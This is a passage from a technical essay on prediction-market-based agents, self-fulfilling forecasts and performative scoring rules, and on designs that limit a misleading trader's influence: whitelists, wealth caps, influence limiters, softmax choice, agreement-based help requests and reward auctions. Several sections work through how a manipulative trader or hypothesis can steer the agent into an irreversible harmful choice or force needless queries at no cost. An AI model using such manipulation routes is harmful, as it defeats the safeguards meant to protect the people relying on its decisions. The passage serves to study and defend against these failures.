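A trader that pushes this price away from 80 cents makes its own bets lose. To hold the price at 60 cents, it has to sell, losing 40 cents a share because the sentence is true at that price. To hold it at 90 cents, it has to buy, losing 90 cents a share because the sentence is then false. If the trader must trade one share a day, 3 dollars last seven days at 60 cents or three days at 90 cents.

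Self-reference therefore gives a trader free influence only if raising a sentence's price makes that sentence more likely to be true.

### Choosing the best self-fulfilling belief

In the bank example, an agent that understood how prices affect the outcome would prefer the low price. *Fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, turns this preference into a rule. Abram Demski wrote about it in 2023 and credited the ideas mainly to Garrabrant, Eisenstat and himself.

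In FixDT, a belief is a map $b$ from a set of probabilities $p$ to the probabilities that would be correct if the agent adopted $p$. The agent must choose a fixed point, where $b(p) = p$, so that adopting the probabilities doesn't make them wrong. Among the fixed points, it chooses the one with the highest expected utility. In the bank example, this means believing that the bank will survive.

Learning the map is the hard part. Demski imagines the agent's belief as a weighted average of hypotheses and compares the weights to traders' wealth. One hypothesis is the true map $b_{\text{true}}$. A misleading one, $b_{\text{false}}$, moves every forecast halfway towards the bad fixed point. The two hypotheses agree at that point, so observations there never count against $b_{\text{false}}$. With enough weight, $b_{\text{false}}$ can remove the good fixed point.

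The bank example shows how much weight this takes. Let $p$ be the probability of failure. The true map gives 0 when $p$ is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above, with a steep continuous rise in between, and the false map gives $(p+1)/2$. If the false map has weight $w$, a fixed point below 0.5 must satisfy

$$p = w\,\frac{p+1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{w}{2-w}.$$

At $w = 0.5$, the agent can settle on a 1/3 chance of failure. The agent then leaves its savings in, the bank survives, and the false map loses weight because it raised the forecast. Once $w$ exceeds 2/3, the formula gives a value above 0.5, where it no longer applies, so the only remaining fixed point is certain failure. The bank fails as predicted, and the false map keeps its weight forever.

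Demski considers this closely related to bets that are void when the agent avoids an action. He also distinguishes attracting fixed points from repelling ones. Near an attracting point, the actual probability is closer to the point than the forecast is, so hypotheses that push towards the point keep turning out to be right, whereas near a repelling point they keep turning out to be wrong. He suspects that an agent can learn only the attracting points, which may be the bad ones.

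His example is a news network that reports on bank runs and finds about 5 percent more of them each week than it forecast. Its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the runs keep increasing. The network could cut every forecast by 10 percent to discourage runs, but viewers who noticed could add the 10 percent back.

### Paying forecasters whose forecasts matter

Researchers call a forecast performative if it can change the event it predicts. The usual theory of paying forecasters excludes such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the exclusion to McCarthy, who explicitly assumed in a 1956 paper that the forecaster couldn't influence the event.

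*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert whose forecast of a yes-or-no event can affect whether it happens. Strictly proper scoring rules normally give honest forecasts the best expected score, but they do not deter this expert from manipulating the event. Chan also constructs a simple class of rules that does deter manipulation in a model with audits.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the problem more generally. In one of their examples, a newspaper forecasts a bank run with probability $p$, readers react, and the actual probability becomes

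$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are fixed points, so each is correct once the newspaper publishes it. The table uses the quadratic scoring rule, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a run. It gives a score of $2p - p^2 - (1-p)^2$ if there is a run and $2(1-p) - p^2 - (1-p)^2$ if there isn't.

| Forecast of a run | Actual probability | Average score |
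|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 8.1 percent | 0.838 |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 0.820 |
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 0.520 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 0.820 |
| 100 percent | 94.6 percent | 0.892 |

An expert that maximises this score forecasts that a run is certain, giving up a little accuracy for an event that is easier to predict. If the expert had to choose a fixed point, it would be indifferent between forecasting a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of a run.

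Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores higher. If the way the world reacts is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They also show that for a yes-or-no event and the quadratic rule, the best forecast's error is at most half the forecast's influence, so if changing the forecast by 10 points changes the actual probability by at most 2 points, the best forecast is off by at most 10 points.

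For yes-or-no events, some scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously between forecasts. The researchers describe paying millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a rule that makes forecasts accurate gives the expert a preference between fixed points, and that preference doesn't depend on whether a bank run is good or bad.

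These results concern a single expert, but the paper also analyses a simple prediction market, which is closer to LIA. The market's forecast is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' forecasts, as it is among Kelly bettors. In equilibrium, a trader with a share $w$ of the money is off by at most $w$ times the bound for a single expert. If the actual probability moves by at most half as much as the market's forecast, then under the quadratic rule a trader with 1 percent of the money is off by at most 0.25 percentage points, while a trader with 90 percent could be off by as much as 22.5. If all the traders are small, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point.

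Dividing the money among many traders therefore makes the forecast accurate, but it doesn't select the better fixed point. In the newspaper example, a market of small traders could settle near 10 percent or near 90. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss learning procedures that adjust a forecast towards the observed outcome without counting the forecast's own influence as a benefit. These procedures also lead to fixed points, and which one depends on the starting forecast. They consider this safer than an expert that picks the fixed point to improve its score. But a trader that can set the starting price could still pick the fixed point while making accurate bets.

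The 2025 paper studies conditional forecasts as a way to get reliable predictions. For the bank, these could give one probability of failure for a high price and another for a low price, so the agents would see that a low price keeps the bank open. But if the price is high every day, nobody tests the forecast for a low price, and a trader can again distort it without losing money.

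## Which changes to the market or the decision rule would limit a trader's influence?

In most of the examples so far, an agent takes the action with the highest forecast, and the forecasts come from a market that includes every efficiently computable trader. A designer could change the market so that some traders can move its prices only a little or not at all. The designer could also keep the market and change how the agent uses its prices.

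### Approving traders in advance

A whitelist is a list of approved traders. The designer builds the market like LIA, except that TradingFirm adds up only the approved traders' orders, and the agent reads only the resulting prices. If $F^A_n$ is the approved traders' combined order on day $n$, the prices are

$$\mathbb{P}^A_n = \text{MarketMaker}_n\big(F^A_n,\ \mathbb{P}^A_1, \ldots, \mathbb{P}^A_{n-1}\big).$$

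Excluded traders have no influence on these prices. Suppose two markets use the same whitelist but exclude different sets of traders. On day 1, $F^A_1$ depends only on the approved programs and the theorems published so far, so both markets have the same prices. If the prices agree through day $n-1$, then $F^A_n$ is also the same in both markets, and so are the prices on day $n$. By induction, the prices agree on every day, and so do all the choices the agent bases on them.

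The proof assumes that the approved traders' orders don't depend on the excluded traders. This assumption fails if an approved trader simulates an excluded one or looks up prices in a second market where excluded traders bet. The deductive process must also be free of their influence. It is when it publishes only theorems of arithmetic, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that the market could also predict the bits of a webcam image. If the camera pointed at a screen showing the prices of an open market, the excluded traders could affect the whitelisted market.

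If TradingFirm includes only traders on a whitelist, the market satisfies a weaker version of the logical induction criterion. The derivation of the 3-dollar wealth cap still works, so an approved trader with limited losses also has limited gains and can't exploit the market, but an excluded trader might. With an empty whitelist, for example, every price is 0, and a trader that bought one share of "1+1=2" a day would pay nothing and gain a dollar a day after the proof.

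A designer can recover some of the lost guarantees by approving the traders used to prove them. For example, prices can't swing forever if the designer approves the careful traders described earlier, which never hold more than one share. To prove that the final prices obey probability theory, Garrabrant and colleagues use four simple kinds of trader. One buys a sentence every day after some starting day, and another sells it every day. The other two trade "$\phi$ or $\psi$" against $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately, to correct the prices of sentences that can't both be true. A whitelist with all these traders, for every sentence and starting day, therefore guarantees that prices converge and obey probability theory in the limit.

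But that market's prices would contain very little information before the proofs arrived. None of these traders looks for patterns, so none would push the price of "this far digit of pi is a 7" towards 10 cents. To get forecasts of the consequences of actions, the designer would have to approve traders that are good at forecasting, and a good record is not enough to identify them. The misleading trader in the reservoir example had the same record as the accurate one until the decisive day. The designer might spot its extra instruction in a short, readable program, but not in an obfuscated one. Approving only very fast traders wouldn't exclude it either, because checking the date takes almost no time.

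The designer might approve one trader that copies the prices of an open market, to try to regain some information. Among Kelly bettors, if the copier holds a share $c$ of the money, an excluded trader that moves the open price by $d$ moves the whitelisted price by $cd$. If $c$ is 5 percent, a 60-cent move in the open price moves the whitelisted price by 3 cents. However, the copier gets richer whenever the open market forecasts better than the other approved traders. By the decisive day it could hold nearly all the money, and the whitelist would then give almost no protection.

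In LIA itself, we can't prove that a trader has no influence, because every trader on the list has a positive weight, but we can sometimes show that the influence is tiny. Against the opposing demand assumed earlier (10 more shares for each dollar that the price rises), trader 50's starting wealth can raise a price of 30 cents by less than a quadrillionth of a dollar. But a tiny weight doesn't always mean a tiny influence. As we saw, the same trader can set the price of a sentence that nobody else trades. It could also have a large effect if the traders' orders balance at several different prices. If a list of prices only just passes MarketMaker's test, a tiny extra order can make it fail, and the next list that passes may have very different prices.

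### Capping each trader's share of the money

A designer who can't tell good traders from bad ones could limit all of them equally, for example by capping each trader's share of the money at 1 percent. In a market of Kelly bettors, a trader's price impact can't exceed its share of the money, so no trader could then move a price by more than 1 cent.

Capping each entry's share of the money does not cap a strategy's total share, because LIA's list contains each strategy many times. Garrabrant and colleagues call this list a redundant enumeration. A program that finishes within $n^2$ steps also appears with time limits of $n^3$, $n^4$, and so on, and adding an instruction that does nothing produces more entries. With a cap of 1 percent per entry, a strategy with 80 entries can hold 80 percent of the money.

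The cap slows such a strategy down, because later entries start with less money. If its entries are 10 places apart on the list, each one needs 10 more doublings than the previous one to reach the cap. The eightieth entry then needs 790 more doublings than the first. Those doublings could take a very long time, but the cap sets no fixed limit on the strategy's influence.

The designer could try to merge entries that run the same strategy, but no program can decide in general whether two programs will always place the same orders. Merging entries with identical records instead would group the misleading trader with its accurate twin until the decisive day. If the group then divided its money according to starting weights, the misleading trader would keep its 4-to-1 advantage.

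Leaving the twins separate is actually better in this example. If both reach the cap, they have equal wealth, and the misleading trader loses its 4 to 1 advantage. More generally, suppose all the money belongs to $a$ accurate entries and $m$ misleading ones, each at the cap. If the accurate forecast is 0.9 and the misleading one is 0, the price is

$$0.9 \times \frac{a}{a+m}.$$

With equal numbers of accurate and misleading entries, this is 45 cents, compared with 18 cents before. With three misleading entries for each accurate one, it falls to 22.5 cents. The cap makes the order of the list less important, but the result now depends on how many entries each strategy has.

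A cap also limits the influence of accurate traders. Suppose one trader knows that certain events have a probability of 0.9, while everyone else bets as if it were 0.3. If the accurate trader can't hold more than 10 percent of the money, the price stays at 36 cents however often that trader is right. The market's expected log loss then exceeds the accurate trader's by about 0.64 per round, or 640 over 1,000 rounds. Without the cap, the total excess would never be more than 2.3 if the accurate trader started with 10 percent of the money. In LIA, other entries for the accurate strategy would eventually help, since ten of them could together hold all the money, but a misleading strategy could get around the cap in the same way.

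### Tying influence to past accuracy

Instead of setting a fixed cap, a designer could let traders earn more influence by improving the forecasts. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an algorithm of this kind, the Influence Limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced the year before. They designed it for websites that recommend items based on users' ratings. Such sites attract manipulation. People could already buy high ratings on the news site Digg through a side market, and an attacker can create many fake accounts.

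The algorithm makes recommendations to a target user and records how each rating changes the predictions for that user. If the target later rates the item, the algorithm can measure whether an earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. It then limits each rater's influence on the next item so that the harm from their rating cannot exceed their net contribution so far plus a small allowance of $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and $c$ is the total damage the designer will tolerate.

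Each rater can therefore do at most $c/n$ more harm than good, so an attacker with $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ net damage. This holds no matter how few raters are honest. For example, if $c$ is 1 and $n$ is 1,000, each account starts with an allowance of 0.001.

The drawback is that the algorithm ignores some of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information it discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$. A logarithm could arise if each useful rating doubles an honest rater's allowance. The rater would then need about 10 useful ratings to get from 0.001 to 1, and only about 20 if the designer set the starting allowance at 0.000001 to protect against a million accounts.

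Resnick and Sami also prove that, in the worst case, any equally robust system must discard an amount of information proportional to $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. It takes many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser, so a system that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the informed rater's. If an attacker could create unlimited accounts, a robust system would have to discard all the information from genuine raters.

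LIA's list of traders is infinite, but LIA avoids this last result by giving later traders ever smaller weights. An accurate trader far down the list therefore takes much longer to correct the price than one near the top, because a Kelly bettor with a starting share of $2^{-k}$ limits the market's excess log loss only to $k \ln 2$.

The Influence Limiter does not stop a trader from building up influence and using it all on one item. A rater that improves the predictions by a total of 0.8 can do up to 0.801 damage on the next item, and the algorithm still meets its guarantee. Resnick and Sami say they limit net damage rather than damage on any single item so that informative raters can gain influence over time. They contrast this with a voting system by Wagman and Conitzer that limits how much each participant can change the outcome of a vote. Such a fixed limit would protect a decisive choice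 better, but the market would use less of what accurate traders know.

The algorithm also works only if the target eventually rates the item. If a false rating makes an item look so bad that the target never tries it, nobody measures the damage, just as nobody settles a conditional bet on an action that the agent doesn't take. Resnick and Sami leave adjusting for this selection bias to future work. They also acknowledge that the algorithm counts only a rating's immediate effect, not how it might distort later predictions.

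### A smoother choice rule

An agent that always takes the action with the higher forecast can switch from one action to the other after a tiny change in price. Softmax is a rule that changes the agent's behaviour gradually. For two actions with forecasts $v_1$ and $v_2$, the agent takes the first with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_1 - v_2)/t}},$$

where $t$ is a positive number called the temperature. At a low temperature the agent almost always takes the action with the higher forecast, and at a high temperature it chooses almost at random.

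To see how much a trader can change the choice, differentiate $q$ with respect to the gap $v_1 - v_2$. The slope is $q(1-q)/t$, and $q(1-q)$ is never more than 1/4. If a trader shifts the gap by $s$, it therefore changes the probability of either action by at most

$$\frac{s}{4t}.$$

Among Kelly bettors, if the accurate forecasts are $r_1$ and $r_2$, a trader with a share $w$ of the money can change the gap between the two forecasts by $w(1 + r_1 - r_2)$, which is at most $2w$. For a trader with 1 percent of the money, this limit is 0.02. With $s = 0.02$ and $t = 0.1$, the probability changes by at most 0.05. Under the usual rule, the same trader could reverse a close choice completely.

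The smoother rule sometimes makes the agent take the worse action, even if nobody misleads it. If the better action is worth $g$ more, the expected loss is $g/(1 + e^{g/t})$, which is largest, at about $0.28t$, when $g$ is about $1.28t$. At a temperature of $t = 0.1$, the agent can lose up to 0.028 per choice in expectation, or 25 of the 900 harvests that the reservoir could provide. Lowering the temperature reduces this loss but gives traders more influence.

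Softmax gives little protection against a rich trader. In the reservoir example, a trader with 80 percent of the money lowered the forecast for keeping the reservoir from 0.9 to 0.18 and raised the forecast for draining it from 0 to 0.8. The table shows how likely the agent is to drain the reservoir in each case.

| Temperature | Chance of draining with accurate forecasts | Chance of draining when misled |
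|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 0.2 | 1.1 percent | 95.7 percent |
| 0.5 | 14 percent | 78 percent |
| 1 | 29 percent | 65 percent |

A temperature high enough to help much against this trader makes the agent likely to drain the reservoir even without the trader's influence. At a temperature of 0.1, the chance is only about 1 in 8,100 per choice, but over 1,000 such choices the agent has a 12 percent chance of draining at least one reservoir.

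Softmax also makes the agent explore, because it gives every action a positive probability. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose a misleading trader holds the forecasts at 0.5 for the 5 and 0 for the 10. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent still takes the 10 about once in 149 choices. If the trader has 3 dollars and loses 1 dollar each time the agent takes the 10, the money runs out after about 450 choices.

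### Acting only when the best predictors agree

All the rules so far combine the traders' bets into one forecast, which hides any disagreement between them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use disagreement to decide when to ask for help. Their imitator is a program that learns to act like a demonstrator, such as a human expert, and can ask the demonstrator to choose the action at any time. Much of the earlier theory assumed that the learner could restart after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption, so their results also cover irreversible mistakes.

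The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator choose. At each step it considers only the highest-weighted models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the first three models qualify but the fourth doesn't, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 times 1.

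The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it. Suppose one top model assigns "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and another assigns them 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.1. It lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability of 0.2, which would be zero if all the top models agreed exactly.

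As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the top models, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model has prior weight $w$, it stays among the top models forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. With $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, that probability is at least 99 percent.

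They also limit how often the imitator asks. If $\theta_n$ is the probability of asking at step $n$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \theta_n^3\Big] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

The right side is finite, so the probability of asking must fall towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking. The bound is very loose, at about $5 \times 10^{15}$ for two actions and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above.

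The imitator asked for help far less often in a toy example, where it learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients. A client would quit if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the demonstrator and used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps, with about 12,300 client requests, it asked for help about 487 times on average across 20 runs. No client quit in any run.

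A further theorem covers whole sequences of events. If a disaster would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control, it is also unlikely with the imitator in control, provided the true model stays among the top models. The guarantee can be weak, since the imitator's risk may fall much more slowly than the demonstrator's. The theorem also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

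Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The list of models must include the true demonstrator, which is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The designer must also set $\alpha$ well below the true model's prior weight without knowing that weight. Showing the imitator many of the demonstrator's choices before it starts can help, because the true model usually gains weight as others fail.

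An agent could apply the same idea to forecasts by acting only if all the leading forecasters prefer the same action. In the reservoir example, the misleading trader has 80 percent of the money and its accurate twin has 20 percent. With $\alpha = 0.05$, both count as leading forecasters. They disagree about draining the reservoir, so the agent asks for help before acting. This stops the false bet the first time it appears, even though the misleading trader has a perfect record and nobody knew the date in advance.

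But the accurate twin counts only if it has enough money. If the misleading trader comes 20 places earlier on LIA's list, it has about a million times as much money as its twin, so $\alpha$ would have to be below one millionth. Many more forecasters would then count, and they would disagree more often. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 to one millionth multiplies the bound on queries by about $10^{14}$.

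Every leading forecaster can also force the agent to ask for help. In the imitation setting, each answer tests the models' predictions, so a model that keeps predicting the demonstrator wrongly soon loses its weight. Forecasts about the results of actions don't have this protection. A misleading trader could accurately forecast the results of keeping the reservoir and falsely claim that draining it would be even better. If the helper always keeps the reservoir, the bet on draining it is void each time, and the trader can keep forcing questions without losing money. The designer could avoid this by having traders bet on what the helper would choose, since every question settles those bets. But the agent would then learn to match the helper's choices rather than find better ones.

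The rule is also harder to apply to LIA than to a list of models. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that LIA's traders need not be predictors. For example, the trader that compares a sentence with its double negation does not estimate whether the sentence is true. An agreement rule would have to ignore such traders or work out what their orders imply about each action.

### Making traders pay for control

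In the five-and-ten problem, a misleading trader can lower the forecast for the 10 at almost no cost. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a decision rule that prevents this by replacing traders with hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that recommends one option in each round and promises a reward between 0 and 1 for taking it. It can promote an option by promising a high reward, but it can't forecast the reward for any other option.

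The agent also estimates its reward in each round, and Oesterheld and colleagues require two things of it. On average, its estimates must not exceed its rewards in the long run. Write $e_n$ for the estimate and $r_n$ for the reward in round $n$. For every positive margin, the average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \le N} (e_n - r_n)$$

must eventually stay below that margin.

The other requirement is that the agent have a good reason for rejecting a hypothesis. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more reward than the agent's estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must also test the hypothesis infinitely often by following its recommendation, and the total reward in the tests minus the total promised must fall without limit over the rounds of rejection. A hypothesis whose recommendations always yield at least the promised reward can't have such a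 record, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

The paper's basic guarantee applies when a fast program can pick out an option in each round and compute a reward $L_n$ that the option is sure to give if the agent takes it. In the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of $L_n$. To prove this, consider the hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of exactly $L_n$. The option always gives that much when taken, so from some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least $L_n$. Since the agent doesn't overestimate on average, it must also receive at least that much on average.

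Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a regular allowance so that it can afford to be tested infinitely often. In one version, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run.

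In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the 10 and promises a reward of 1. Its allowance lets it bid the full amount from the second round on. To make the agent take the 5, another hypothesis must then bid 1 for a reward of 0.5, losing 0.5 each time. In the first million rounds, the other hypotheses together receive about 9.3 in allowances, plus at most 1 in profit from the first round, so the agent takes the 5 at most 20 times. The exploration rule discussed earlier led to an estimated 3,500 mistakes in a million choices, even at the best exploration rate.

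The result is much worse if the good hypothesis comes later on the list. Suppose it is tenth, and an earlier hypothesis honestly bids 0.5 for the 5. The tenth hypothesis needs more than 0.5 to win, which takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds to accumulate with this allowance. If hypothesis $i$ instead receives $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$ in round $n$, the wait falls to about 660 rounds. But all the hypotheses together receive about 3,300 in the first million rounds instead of 24, and misleading hypotheses can spend their share on wrong choices.

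Oesterheld and colleagues prefer this approach to a logical inductor with random exploration, because they don't think a theory of rational choice should require agents to randomise. They also conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build agents that satisfy their criterion.

The criterion does not prevent a single disastrous decision. Suppose an accurate hypothesis recommends keeping the reservoir and bids 0.9. A misleading hypothesis with a wealth of 1 can bid all of it on draining the reservoir, win the auction and receive no reward. The valley then loses 810 harvests, while the hypothesis loses 1. The second hypothesis on the list could save that much from its allowance alone in 31 rounds, without ever making a useful recommendation.

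The basic guarantee doesn't help, because one bad round has no effect on a long-run average. If later rewards are low because the reservoir is gone, the agent still satisfies the criterion if it lowers its estimates to match. Oesterheld and colleagues also define good choices myopically, by the reward in the current round, not the effect on later rounds. If the reward for draining the reservoir were only this year's harvest, even an honest hypothesis might recommend it.

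A designer could make it more expensive for a misleading hypothesis to buy a harmful choice by measuring all rewards in the same units. Suppose rewards are counted in harvests, including those of later years. The honest hypothesis then bids 810 to keep the reservoir, and a misleading one has to pay at least 810 to drain it. In general, suppose the better option is worth $v_1$, the worse option gives a reward of $v_2$, and the honest hypothesis can cover a bid of $v_1$. A hypothesis that buys the worse option loses at least $v_1 - v_2$, which is the harm it does. Its total harm therefore can't exceed the allowance it has received plus its profits from earlier choices. If each earlier choice was worth at most one harvest, the misleading hypothesis would need hundreds of profitable choices to save up 810. In LIA, by contrast, a trader can do the same damage for less than 3 dollars.

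However, the honest hypothesis needs just as much wealth. If it has only 50, it can bid only 50, and a misleading hypothesis can drain the reservoir by bidding 51. A larger allowance would let the honest hypothesis bid more, but the misleading one would also receive an allowance.
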